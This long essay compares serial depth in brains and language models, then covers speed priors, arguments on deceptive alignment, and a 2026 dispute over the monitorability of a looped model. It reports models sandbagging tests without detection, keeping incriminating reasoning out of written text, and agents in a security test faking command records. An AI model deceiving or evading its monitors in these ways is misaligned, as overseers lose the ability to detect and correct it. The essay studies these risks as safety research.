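Recognition can take well under half a second. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, showed people unfamiliar photographs for 20 ms each and asked them to respond only to those with an animal. Electrical signals from the brain began to differ between the two kinds of photograph after about 150 ms, or 30 steps at 5 ms each. A later review, *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* (2013), reports hand responses starting at 250 ms and selective eye movements as early as 100 to 120 ms.

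Practice doesn't seem to speed up visual categorization. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks and found that they were no faster at categorizing those than new ones. The researchers inferred that the number of processing stages can't be reduced.

Such speeds suggested that a single sweep of signals from the eye through a few visual areas, like one pass through a feed-forward network, is enough to recognise an object. Harder images need more than one sweep. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, the last area in this sequence. They compared ordinary images with ones that monkeys and people recognise better than feed-forward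 networks do. For the difficult images, enough information to identify the object appeared about 30 ms later, which is time for about six more steps.

Feed-forward networks explained about half of the variation in the first responses to an image. They explained less than a fifth of the variation between 150 and 200 ms, when the answers for many of the difficult images emerged. Very deep networks and shallower networks with recurrent connections both predicted these late responses better. Kar and colleagues take this to mean that recurrence does roughly the same job as extra layers. Recurrence has a similar role in a looped transformer.

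Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, studied recurrence in people by showing a distracting pattern soon after each picture. The pattern should disrupt recurrent processing while leaving the first sweep intact. People chose correctly between two answers 79% of the time when the pattern came after 17 ms and 88% of the time when it came after 600 ms. Brain recordings indicated that recurrence affects vision from about 100 ms, with later phases at around 175 and 300 ms. The first sweep therefore supports a good deal of recognition, although this conclusion depends on how well the pattern disrupts recurrence without affecting the first sweep.

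The brain also takes longer to recognise objects under other difficult viewing conditions. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* (2018) reported that information about an object's category emerged later in the brain when people saw images more briefly. *Beyond core object recognition* (2019) found that people need recurrent processing to recognise partly hidden objects.

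The hundred-step rule still applies to recurrent processing, because it limits the number of sequential steps whether each step uses new neurons or reuses the same ones. Recurrence lets the brain use more of the available steps when an image is hard.

### How far ahead people plan

The rule applies only to quick acts. Feldman stated it for simple behaviours, and Rumelhart for processes that last about a second. A person who thinks for an hour has time for 720,000 steps, and can link them into one long chain by keeping intermediate results in mind or on paper.

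For example, researchers can estimate how far ahead people look when they plan in games. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a search program to each person's moves. The program scores positions by the patterns on the board, extends the most promising line of moves and drops poor ones. It sometimes overlooks a pattern, as people do. Planning depth is the length of the best line it finds, counting both players' moves.

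The best-fitting depth was four to six moves. In a group of 30 people, it rose by about one move over five sessions, and their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo rating scale used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Planning depth also rose among 1,000 people who played the game on their phones.

The players planned further ahead in later sessions even though they moved faster, so they searched deeper in fewer neural steps. The more skilled players were also better at reconstructing the important patterns on a board from memory. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that seeing these patterns more clearly lets experts evaluate more positions per second. Better pattern recognition thus makes each step of a search more productive, and a language model could improve in the same way without extra layers.

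Raising the time limit from 5 to 20 seconds per move increased the estimated depth of people's search by only about 0.6 moves. The extra time didn't make them play better, perhaps because they also overlooked more patterns.

In chess, the benefit of more time depends on the position. *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) compares two positions that had each come up thousands of times online. A deep computer search picks the same move as a shallow search in the first position, but in the second it finds a move that raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Players with more time thought for longer in both positions, but chose better moves only in the second. The improvement levelled off as the time increased, and was largest for weaker players. Stronger players already chose quite good moves in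 one-minute games.

Beginners may hardly look ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people about 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants. A model that looks one move ahead explained 81% of the variation in people's judgements of how the games would turn out, while one that looks about five moves ahead explained 65%. The one-move model judges a game by simulating it about six times. Although each move takes little planning, simulating a 20-move game still requires 20 choices in sequence.

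These depths are estimates from models. The program of van Opheusden and colleagues predicted how long people thought and where they looked, which supports the view that people search in a similar way. But the program plans later moves only loosely, and it often keeps searching after its choice is settled. A more realistic stopping rule lowered the estimated depth. Players' own accounts and some earlier studies also suggest smaller depths.

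### Neural steps, layers and written tokens

A neural step takes far fewer operations in a row than a transformer layer. Feldman puts the number of connections per neuron at about 10,000. Suppose a neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires when the total is high enough. By the method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one step then takes about 16 operations in a row: one to multiply, 14 to add in pairs and one to compare. By this count, a quick human act of a hundred steps has a depth of about 1,600, no deeper than one pass of Gemma 3 1B, a small language model whose 26 layers have an upper bound of 4,490.

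But a neuron may do more than add its inputs. Each of the branches that receive them, called dendrites, may do its own computation, and Feldman allowed that the basic unit could be a group of dendrites instead of a whole neuron. The estimate of 1,600 could therefore be much too low.

In slow thought, as in written reasoning, each short computation starts from the result of the previous one. Both can also carry little information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys only about ten bits per second, even though the senses handle thousands of items in parallel. At that rate, a person would take nearly two seconds to produce a 17-bit token. People also seem to plan along one line at a time. Caltech's article about this research, *Thinking Slowly*, gives the example of a chess player who can explore only one possible sequence of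 moves at once.

When a language model chooses a word, only that word returns to its first layer. When a person silently says "left", the neural activity behind the choice can persist, including any doubts. A person can also picture a chessboard without describing it. In this respect, working memory is closer to network designs that feed the internal state back in than to a written chain of thought. But a transformer can reread every word it has written, while people soon forget details unless they write them down.

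A forward pass also has a definite beginning and end, and nothing in the brain clearly corresponds to it. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (2025), every forward connection in the main pathway for recognising objects has at least one parallel connection that is not purely forward. *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* (2013) argues that later areas send signals back as soon as they receive any, so no processing is purely feed-forward. The half second in Feldman's argument is the time between a stimulus and a response, but the brain doesn't stop or reset at either point.

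In the four-in-a-row game, people planned about five moves ahead under a five-second limit, which allows about 1,000 neural steps. In a single pass through 15 layers, the chess network Leela represents a move six turns after the one it is choosing. Planning depth can't be converted into layers, because the games differ and so does the amount of work in each step.

### Does powerful thinking need many steps?

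The hundred-step rule is good evidence that a short chain of steps can do a lot. People can recognise objects, understand sentences and recall facts in about a second, and strong chess players can find good moves quickly. A network with 60 layers may therefore be capable of more than simple reactions.

But people can do these things quickly because they have already learned how. A chess master who sees a good move at once has spent years playing and studying, and much of the search happened during those years. In Millidge's terms, the master's quick judgement is amortised optimization. The hundred steps cover using this knowledge but not acquiring it.

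People usually slow down when they face something unfamiliar. In chess, familiar patterns quickly suggest which moves to consider, but players must then imagine the moves and replies one by one, as *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (2025) describes. The most demanding human work, such as proving a theorem or planning a military campaign, takes far longer than a second and usually involves writing.

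The rule also can't show what a faster machine would gain from more depth. Neurons are too slow to run a chain of 10,000 steps in half a second, so brains had to evolve methods that don't need one. Those methods may be the best for slow neurons, but a faster machine might be able to use better ones.

The human case suggests that a single pass through a network can hold expert judgement and perhaps a short look-ahead. It gives little reason to expect long, original plans there, though it doesn't rule them out. A person who works out an elaborate deception over ten minutes has time for 120,000 neural steps, but nobody knows how many the plan requires.

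## Does a price on computing time make internal search unlikely?

Neurons are slow, so the brain has to do its quick thinking in few steps. If training put a similar price on computation in neural networks, it might favour stored responses over search. The argument has four premises:

1. A search tries many candidates.
2. Each candidate takes time to try.
3. A stored response would do the job equally well.
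4. Training penalises time.

People often leave out the premise about stored responses. That premise fails when situations are too varied for a network to have learned a good response to each. Whether the other premises hold depends on what counts as computing time and how heavily it is penalized.

### Time measured in bits

One way to set an exact price is to treat a learned model as a program and add a charge for running time to its length. Leonid Levin's complexity measure does this. As Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define it, the complexity of an output x is

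Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log₂ t(p, x) over all programs p that produce x,

where |p| is the program's length in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as adding one bit to the program. A 120-bit program that runs for a thousand steps costs about 130, and so does a 110-bit program that runs for a million.

A speed prior assigns lower probabilities to outputs that take longer to compute. Schmidhuber introduced the idea in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) to ask which universes are likely if a program computes them. Under this prior, the probability that our universe will last a thousand times longer than it has so far is at most about one in a thousand.

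Filan and colleagues proposed a variant in which each program p that produces x adds 2^(−|p|)/t to the probability of x, which matches Levin's weighting of length and time. They also showed that in Schmidhuber's version each program adds about 2^(−2|p|)/t, so every bit of length counts twice and time matters less relative to length.

### When brute force breaks even

Suppose the best program for a task has 1,000 bits and runs for 2^20 steps. Its Levin cost is 1,000 + 20 = 1,020. Another program could leave out 30 of those bits and find them by brute force, running every possible version until one passes a test. It would have only 970 bits, but it might have to run 2^30 versions for 2^20 steps each. Its Levin cost would be 970 + 30 + 20, which is also 1,020.

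The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out this balance. Leaving out b bits means trying about 2^b candidates, which adds b to the logarithm of the running time. This cancels the b bits saved, and brute force ends up slightly worse overall because the program also needs code for the loop and the test.

If time is penalised less, brute-force search has the lower total penalty. Suppose running four times as long adds only one bit. The original program's penalty is then 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 bits, and the search's is 970 + 25 = 995. Schmidhuber's original speed prior trades time against length at the same rate, because it counts length twice, which is equivalent to halving the penalty on time. It therefore favours brute-force search over storing the answer, provided that the test is short.

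A more efficient search can still be favored under Levin's penalty on running time. If the program can test the missing bits in three groups of ten, it needs at most 3 × 2^10 = 3,072 tries instead of a billion. Its total falls to about 1,002, which leaves 18 bits for the search code. The penalty would have to be about 2.6 bits per doubling of the running time to cancel that advantage, and higher still for a better search method, so no single penalty rules out every search.

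Levin's penalty on computing time is also very small, since a program may run 2^100 times longer if that makes it 100 bits shorter. Computing bills, by contrast, grow roughly in proportion to the number of operations, so they make a brute-force search over 30 bits prohibitively expensive. But they hardly discourage a search that compares five good candidates, which takes only five evaluations.

### Running time, circuit size and circuit depth

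Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) uses "speed prior" for a family of penalties on a program's running time, a circuit's size or a circuit's depth. Different penalties in this family can rank the same two methods in opposite orders.

Suppose a network has to choose among 1,024 moves. It could score them all in parallel, using 1,000 operations per move in 20 sequential steps, and then find the best in ten rounds of pairwise comparison. Or it could apply a learned rule that takes 5,000 operations in 40 sequential steps.

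| Penalty on | Broad search | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Running time on one processor | 1,025,023 steps | 5,000 steps |
| Circuit size | 1,025,023 operations | 5,000 operations |
| Circuit depth | 30 | 40 |

A penalty on size makes the search about 200 times as expensive as the rule, while a penalty on depth makes it cheaper.

Running time and size agree here only because the search scores every move. A program could instead try moves one at a time and stop at the first that is good enough. If the first move is good enough for 99% of inputs and the rest require trying them all, the program averages about 11,000 steps, although its worst case is still over a million. A circuit needs gates for all 1,024 moves, even if the first is usually good enough.

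Whether the penalty applies to average or worst-case computing time also matters for safety. Paul Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, prefers to penalize the average. If only the slowest input counts, a program can run longer on all the easier ones without a larger penalty, and it could use that time to plan against its developers.

Another weakness of penalising depth alone is that it favours huge lookup tables, because they are shallow. A penalty on size discourages these tables. Hubinger notes that the number of gates is a kind of description length, so penalising size also favours simplicity.

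### Could the smallest circuit be deceptive?

Alignment researchers became interested in these penalties mainly because they might prevent deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has an objective of its own and performs well in training only to keep training from changing it. The model has to work out that it should perform well, which takes computation that an honest model doesn't need.

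In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain such a model, and suspected that it could not. His intuition was that if part of a circuit works out whether to predict well, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just contain the answer "yes". This is hard to prove because the scheming and the useful work may be so entangled that no efficient procedure can separate them.

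Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that the smallest circuit can be deceptive after all:

1. Take a set of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit for all of them contains a learning procedure. One task might be to classify an image, given some labelled examples.
2. For each task, the circuit searches for a policy that does well and then runs it.
3. Suppose that for at least one task, the policy it finds is deceptive.
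4. Combine all the tasks into a single one that begins by picking one of them at random. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the same circuit, so it sometimes runs a deceptive policy.

The penalty doesn't prevent an internal search from finding a deceptive policy. It applies to the whole circuit, so it counts the time spent finding a policy as well as the time spent running it, and a quick search usually doesn't find the fastest policy. A traveller who spends one minute finding a 12-minute route arrives sooner than one who spends ten minutes finding a 10-minute route. Hubinger expects a fast inner search to settle on policies that are easy to find, which tend to be simple ones. Most simple objectives are not the ones the developers intended, so the policy it finds could be deceptive.

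One commenter asked why the smallest circuit would learn a policy instead of already containing it. The commenter argued that people use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write the program themselves, but if they had the program, running it would be faster than learning it. Hubinger replied that storing a policy for every task takes more space as the number of tasks grows, while a learning procedure stays the same size. His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where gradient descent would be hard to beat. The commenter agreed that a table of answers would do worse but still expected a set of good direct heuristics to do better.

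Another commenter noticed that the proof uses no facts about deception or search. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single task is deceptive too. The argument therefore depends on the assumptions in steps 1 and 3, which Hubinger makes plausible but doesn't prove. It still gives a good reason to doubt that a penalty on a circuit will carry over to the policies the circuit finds.

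The penalty might carry over to a circuit's parts if every circuit had to be a tree, in which each gate feeds only one other. Each part would then have to be the smallest circuit that does its job. But a tree has to recompute any result it uses more than once, which would probably make it useless for most tasks.

### Penalising time and length together

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues that the right mixture of penalties would favour honest models. It compares three kinds of program that all optimise something. The figures in this table are invented, but they follow the essay's reasoning about which programs are longer and which are slower.

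| Program | Bits for objectives and checks | Extra steps per input |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: stores an objective that fits the training | 50 | 0 |
| Slow deceptive: stores a simpler objective and works out each time what training rewards | 5 | 1,000 |
| Fast deceptive: stores both objectives and checks whether training is over | 60 | 10 |

The fast deceptive program is longer and slower than the honest one, so it scores worse under any mixture of the length and time penalties. The slow deceptive program is 45 bits shorter than the honest one, so it scores better only if the penalty per step is less than 0.045 bits.

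Hubinger points out that this argument is weaker if programs have memory. If the slow program can work out once what training rewards, store the result and read it back in one step, its extra time averages only 1.1 steps per input over 10,000 inputs. The penalty per step would then have to be about 41 bits to favor the honest program, roughly 900 times as much as before.

Commenters on the essay raised two other problems. The essay treats a mesa-optimizer as a general search procedure with a replaceable goal, but training may not produce a model in which the two are separate. The essay also doesn't cover every dangerous model. For example, a model trained to guard a diamond might learn to fool the cameras its overseers use to monitor it. It would be pursuing what training rewarded, so it would have no second objective to hide and no extra computing time to be penalized for.

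The honest program in this comparison also searches, so even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a penalty favours some optimizers over others. It gives no reason to expect that a network won't search internally.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives rough estimates of the penalties. Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can perform at most 10,000 steps in a row. If it spends ten of them deciding to do well in training before it starts on the task, it loses 0.1% of its steps. Carlsmith estimates that storing a more complicated objective takes at most a millionth (0.0001%) of the network's parameters. Carlsmith therefore guesses that the extra time deception takes outweighs the complexity it saves.

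That comparison assumes that a given percentage of steps matters about as much as the same percentage of parameters, which nobody has shown. The ten steps also take little away from the task if the network can work on it at the same time. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and adds that such small differences could be outweighed by other influences, such as how early the developers stop training.

### What a strong penalty would do to performance

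A strong enough penalty on computing time might make a model worse at its job. Hubinger gives the example of a program that learns to simulate spheres bouncing in a box. With 100 spheres, checking every pair for collisions takes 4,950 checks. If the spheres stay in ten separate groups of ten during training, checking only within groups takes 450. The penalty favours checking only within groups, and the program fails as soon as the groups mix. More varied training data would prevent this failure, but developers can't always know what variety a model will need.

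Experiments on real networks show a pattern called double descent. As a network grows, its performance on new data first improves, then gets worse near the size at which it can just fit all its training data, and then improves again. The smallest network that fits the data would therefore be near the worst point. But as one commenter pointed out, these experiments mostly vary width, so they are stronger evidence against penalising size than against penalising depth. Hubinger adds that networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, which suggests that developers could penalise depth without losing much performance. Unfortunately, a broad search would incur little of that penalty.

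Theoretical work by Filan and colleagues suggests that a mild penalty on computing time does little harm to prediction. They proved that, on any fixed sequence a program can compute in polynomial time, the number of errors their speed prior makes grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. It would make only slightly more errors on a sequence a thousand times longer. But their prior uses Levin's penalty, which is too mild to rule out a clever search.

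Hubinger thinks that favouring speed would probably make models safer but might make them less competitive. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, which summarises another of Hubinger's arguments, describes the loss of performance as too great for the strategy to be practical.

### Does training charge for time at all?

In a standard transformer, every forward pass uses the same number of layers and operations, whether the network searches or not. Gradient descent therefore can't reward the network for finishing early. According to a comment on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, training tends to favour small weights instead.

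Search still uses layers and weights that could do something else. Suppose a 60-layer network gets all it can from its heuristics in 40 layers. A search that fits in the other 20 takes nothing from the heuristics, so training will favour it if it improves predictions at all. If the heuristics could use all 60 layers well, the search has to improve predictions by more than giving up some of those layers would worsen them. The loss from making room for search thus depends on how scarce capacity is, and it can differ between networks and change during training.

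Some training methods penalise computing time directly. In a network that repeats a loop until it decides to stop, a ponder cost adds a penalty for each extra loop. If the penalty is 0.01 per loop and a search takes five more loops, training favours the search whenever it reduces the error by more than 0.05. The penalty therefore removes only searches that help a little. Scoring many candidates in parallel within one loop doesn't increase the penalty.

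Penalties on computing time can work, as Wu, Heo and Tan showed by penalising late stops. But not all looped models have such a penalty, and Ouro's training didn't favour stopping early.

Developers also have limited computation to allocate when they choose a model's size. With a budget of 1,200 loops, they can train on 400 examples at three loops each or 300 at four. The best choice depends on what else is scarce, since looping is more useful when memory for weights is limited. This kind of limit restricts how much computation of any kind the model can do. Once the developers have fixed the design, it no longer affects whether gradient descent produces search or heuristics within that limit.

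When training reasoning models, developers can subtract a penalty from the reward for each token the model writes. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) give a theoretical reason to penalize computing time. If a program can check the answers to a problem, a model with unlimited time can solve it by trying every possible answer, without having learned anything. To solve it faster, the model needs information from its training. They prove that the logarithm of the largest possible speed-up equals the amount of information that the training data and the solution share. For example, cutting a million tries to a thousand takes at least ten bits of relevant information.

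On this account, penalizing computing time encourages a model to store knowledge, as in the original argument. But stored knowledge can shorten a search without replacing it. In this example, the model still has a thousand candidates to try.

A penalty on written tokens also applies only to the part of a search that the model writes down. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point and each token subtracts 0.0001. A model that writes 2,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time averages 0.70. If it could instead work inside its forward passes, write ten tokens and be right 75% of the time, it would average about 0.75. Training would then favour the less accurate method because the penalty doesn't count computation inside forward passes.

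In practice, the strength of this effect depends on how much a model can learn to do without writing. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI linked unwritten reasoning mainly to better text prediction after pretraining, which suggests that length penalties have not been its main source so far. Still, a developer who adds such a penalty to save money rewards the model for moving its search from readable text into its activations.

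## Are leading models leaving fixed depth behind?

As of early December 2026, no leading language model is publicly known to use full recurrence, in which the internal state passes from token to token and the chain of hidden steps can grow without limit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, comes closest because it reportedly runs some of its layers more than once. A model that runs its layers twice for every token has a larger depth, but that depth is still fixed. The dispute over Astra is therefore partly about whether loops have already made its reasoning harder to monitor, and partly about what other developers will build next.

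### The leak and OpenAI's reply

According to the blogger Reece (*Astra*, 2026), the technology news site The Information first reported on the night of 1 September that the model Astra uses recurrent depth, and that the technique resembles the one Geiping and colleagues used for Huginn. The site cited a person with knowledge of Astra's development. A year earlier, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had cited the Huginn paper in the joint paper by Korbak and colleagues on monitoring written reasoning.

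Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X about four hours later. He wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and said, as quoted earlier, that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that Pachocki also promised more details of the architecture. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Three days later, Pachocki published an essay on AI risk that discusses monitoring at length but doesn't describe the architecture. In November, Redwood Research still relied on press reports for the claim that Astra has loops.

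| Claim about Astra | Source |
|---|---|
| It runs some layers several times per token | The Information, citing an unnamed person |
| OpenAI limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible | OpenAI researchers, according to Kahn |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki |
| Its reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's | OpenAI's system card |
| How many loops it runs, and whether the number varies | Not public |

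"Within a factor of two" could mean anything from half of GPT-4's depth to twice that depth, and OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. For example, if its predecessor had two thirds of GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's depth, Astra is three times as deep as its predecessor. Redwood Research expects ordinary scaling to take about five and a half years to triple depth. But a tripling is the top of the range, and Pachocki's statement is also compatible with no increase at all.

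Pachocki also didn't say whether the figure covers one forward pass or a whole answer. This would matter if Astra's loops shared their stored keys and values, because the hidden chain would then grow with every token.

### What the system card found

OpenAI tests monitorability by having another model look for misbehaviour. The monitor is given only the written reasoning, only the actions, or everything, and its score is the share of misbehaviour it catches. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. The card also says, in a passage quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, that even monitors with full access did significantly worse than on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

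Astra is also much better than Sol and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking at controlling its written reasoning when told to. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, an essay from September 2026, quotes success rates of 60.9% for Astra, 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking when the reasoning is 750 to 1,250 tokens long.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, but it could not hide longer calculations. When it solved mathematics problems while doing another task, a monitor that could read everything and was looking for such problems always detected them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

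That is roughly what we would expect if depth is capped, since a short plan fits inside a forward pass and a long one has to go into the text. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* points out that written reasoning can help a hidden plan without revealing it. The model can write down the harmless steps and keep only the incriminating ones inside the pass, so it may be able to carry out a longer plan than its ability without written reasoning suggests.

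### Did the loops cause it?

OpenAI's researchers mostly explain the drop by causes other than architecture. Tomek Korbak attributed it to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in architecture or direct training pressure on the written reasoning. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three causes. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, which OpenAI has to supervise. They have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining has also made them more capable without writing anything down.

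Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, also doubts that looping is responsible. Raschka describes a looped transformer as just reusing its layers. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) examines the rumour that Astra hides its chain of thought. According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese translation, *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, Raschka argues that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. Luna, a sibling of Sol, uses 80% more tokens to reach similar performance, yet nobody concludes from this that Sol is less interpretable.

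This is a good explanation of why Astra writes less, but shorter reasoning can't account for two other OpenAI findings. Monitors did worse on Astra at most output lengths, and Astra controlled its reasoning better even among texts of similar length. But neither finding points to loops in particular. Claude models already had more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's earlier models did, possibly because Anthropic had accidentally trained on that reasoning.

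*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that the drop is too large for the general trend in capabilities to explain. It notes that OpenAI's own research in March found that reinforcement learning reduces a model's control over its reasoning, whereas Korbak found that Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning. It suggests that something else changed, perhaps the architecture or an accidental training pressure. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

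Part of the disagreement may come from treating intelligence and architecture as separate causes. If loops help a model predict text, they also make it more intelligent, and some of their effect on monitoring would look like an effect of intelligence. OpenAI could separate the two effects by training two smaller models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and comparing how well monitors do on each once both predict text equally well. It doesn't appear to have published such a test.

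According to the system card, the UK AI Security Institute may have overestimated how hard a mathematics problem Astra can solve without writing anything down, because some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. The institute also had too little time to finish testing how well Astra evades monitors when it works as an agent.

### Two loops or ten thousand steps

The critics Kahn interviewed or quoted mostly worried about precedent. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before Pachocki's reply that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless". Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI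 didn't.

A rough calculation best shows how much further leading models could go. Suppose a model has 60 layers and searches in rounds, using ten layers per round to propose something, evaluate it and revise it.

| Design | Layers in a row without readable text | Rounds of search |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer runs once | 60 | 6 |
| Each layer runs twice | 120 | 12 |
| Each layer runs 32 times | 1,920 | 192 |
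| State fed back over 10,000 tokens | 600,000 | 60,000 |

A model with two loops can make a few more corrections before it writes each token, but its first layer then has to start again from the text. A fully recurrent model can continue the search with its whole state intact, for 5,000 times as many rounds.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and some of them faked records of the commands they had run. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate, relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. He uses the case to illustrate the danger of extensive hidden reasoning, which could have let the agents construct an elaborate false account of the whole episode without writing down any of the planning. The number of rounds matters because such an account has to stay consistent with many earlier details. Twelve rounds might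 be enough for one fake record but probably not for a long series of them.

Several people therefore judged Astra less harshly once they knew about the factor of two. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project first called the news "very bad if true", but later described the change as a minor increase in depth. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers, but thought that a slide towards many loops would be very bad. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Larsen and others published in April 2025, a fictional company adopts full recurrence in March 2027. Astra doesn't fulfil that forecast, since a small number of loops isn't full recurrence.

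Looping still makes it easier to increase a model's serial depth. A developer has to add and train new layers to double the depth of a standard model, but can deepen a looped model by running its existing layers more times. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research worried that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence. That might not improve the model, since many looped models gain little from extra loops or get worse.

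### What other developers have built

The designs of open-weight models are public, so outsiders can check them. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small Chinese model from July 2026, runs the same 22 layers twice, for a total of 44 layers in sequence. Its developers trained it with loops from the start, on 28 trillion tokens. A third loop improved its predictions, but not enough to justify the extra computation. Ouro, the four-loop model described earlier, comes from ByteDance.

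Moonshot's much larger Kimi-K3 uses recurrent layers instead of loops, which Redwood Research classes as a moderate increase in depth. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma departs further from the standard design, but it is a modest-sized open model, not the company's flagship. Redwood Research would be surprised if any closed model had a depth of more than 34,000, twice its ceiling for open models with written reasoning. That figure is an educated guess, because companies don't publish their models' depths. No statement like Pachocki's appears to be public for Claude or Gemini.

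Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) recommends that, "all else equal", developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. The brief doesn't settle what a developer should do if recurrence made a model cheaper or more capable, so Adler's red line was more of an expectation than a rule.

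### Cost against readability

Recurrent depth lets a model reach a given depth with fewer weights. It doesn't reduce the computing power used per prompt at that depth, though Kahn describes it as a way to do so. In the translation that 华尔街见闻 published, Raschka explains that two passes through Nanbeige's 22 layers take about as much computation as one pass through 44 distinct layers, and store as many keys and values. About a quarter of Nanbeige's three billion parameters lie outside the looped layers, so a version with 44 distinct layers would need about 5.25 billion.

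A looped model could still be cheaper to use if it wrote less. Suppose a second loop doubles the cost of each token. A model that used to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning would then be cheaper if it needed fewer than 5,000. If it needed 4,000, its answers would cost 20% less, but it would be harder to monitor because it would write down 6,000 fewer tokens of reasoning.

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report from the think tank IAPS, treats this as a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if developers kept reasoning readable, but a company that does so alone could lose customers to a cheaper rival. The seriousness of the problem depends on the "monitorability tax", the report's term for the cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable.

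Readable reasoning has commercial value too. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects monitoring and control to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers soon, and *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* adds that irresponsible developers will also struggle to sell systems that nobody can rely on. In its system card, OpenAI promises not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The card doesn't define the limit, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes.

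Feeding the state from token to token makes training hard to run in parallel and means reinforcement learning needs more compute, whereas loops within a token leave training parallel. For now, these constraints favour a small number of loops. If someone finds a way to train full recurrence efficiently, the main reason for developers to avoid it will be that they want to keep reasoning readable.

### Proposals to disclose or limit depth

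A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research proposed that companies regularly report the depth of any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This would include internal prototypes, since an unsuitable design is easier to stop early. Outside evaluators would verify the reports and could interview employees instead of seeing the architecture. Employees would also have a way to report false claims to the evaluators. About every six months, companies would also share their evidence on monitorability. They would publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

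The policy analyst Dean Ball drew a similar lesson from the dispute, in which people argued about a technical question on social media with almost no facts. He wanted laws that establish independent audits. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the leak itself, because publishing technical methods helps other developers catch up. Redwood Research accepts that its plan would reveal some intellectual property, but considers the public interest strong enough to justify this. A single number for depth reveals much less than a description of the design.

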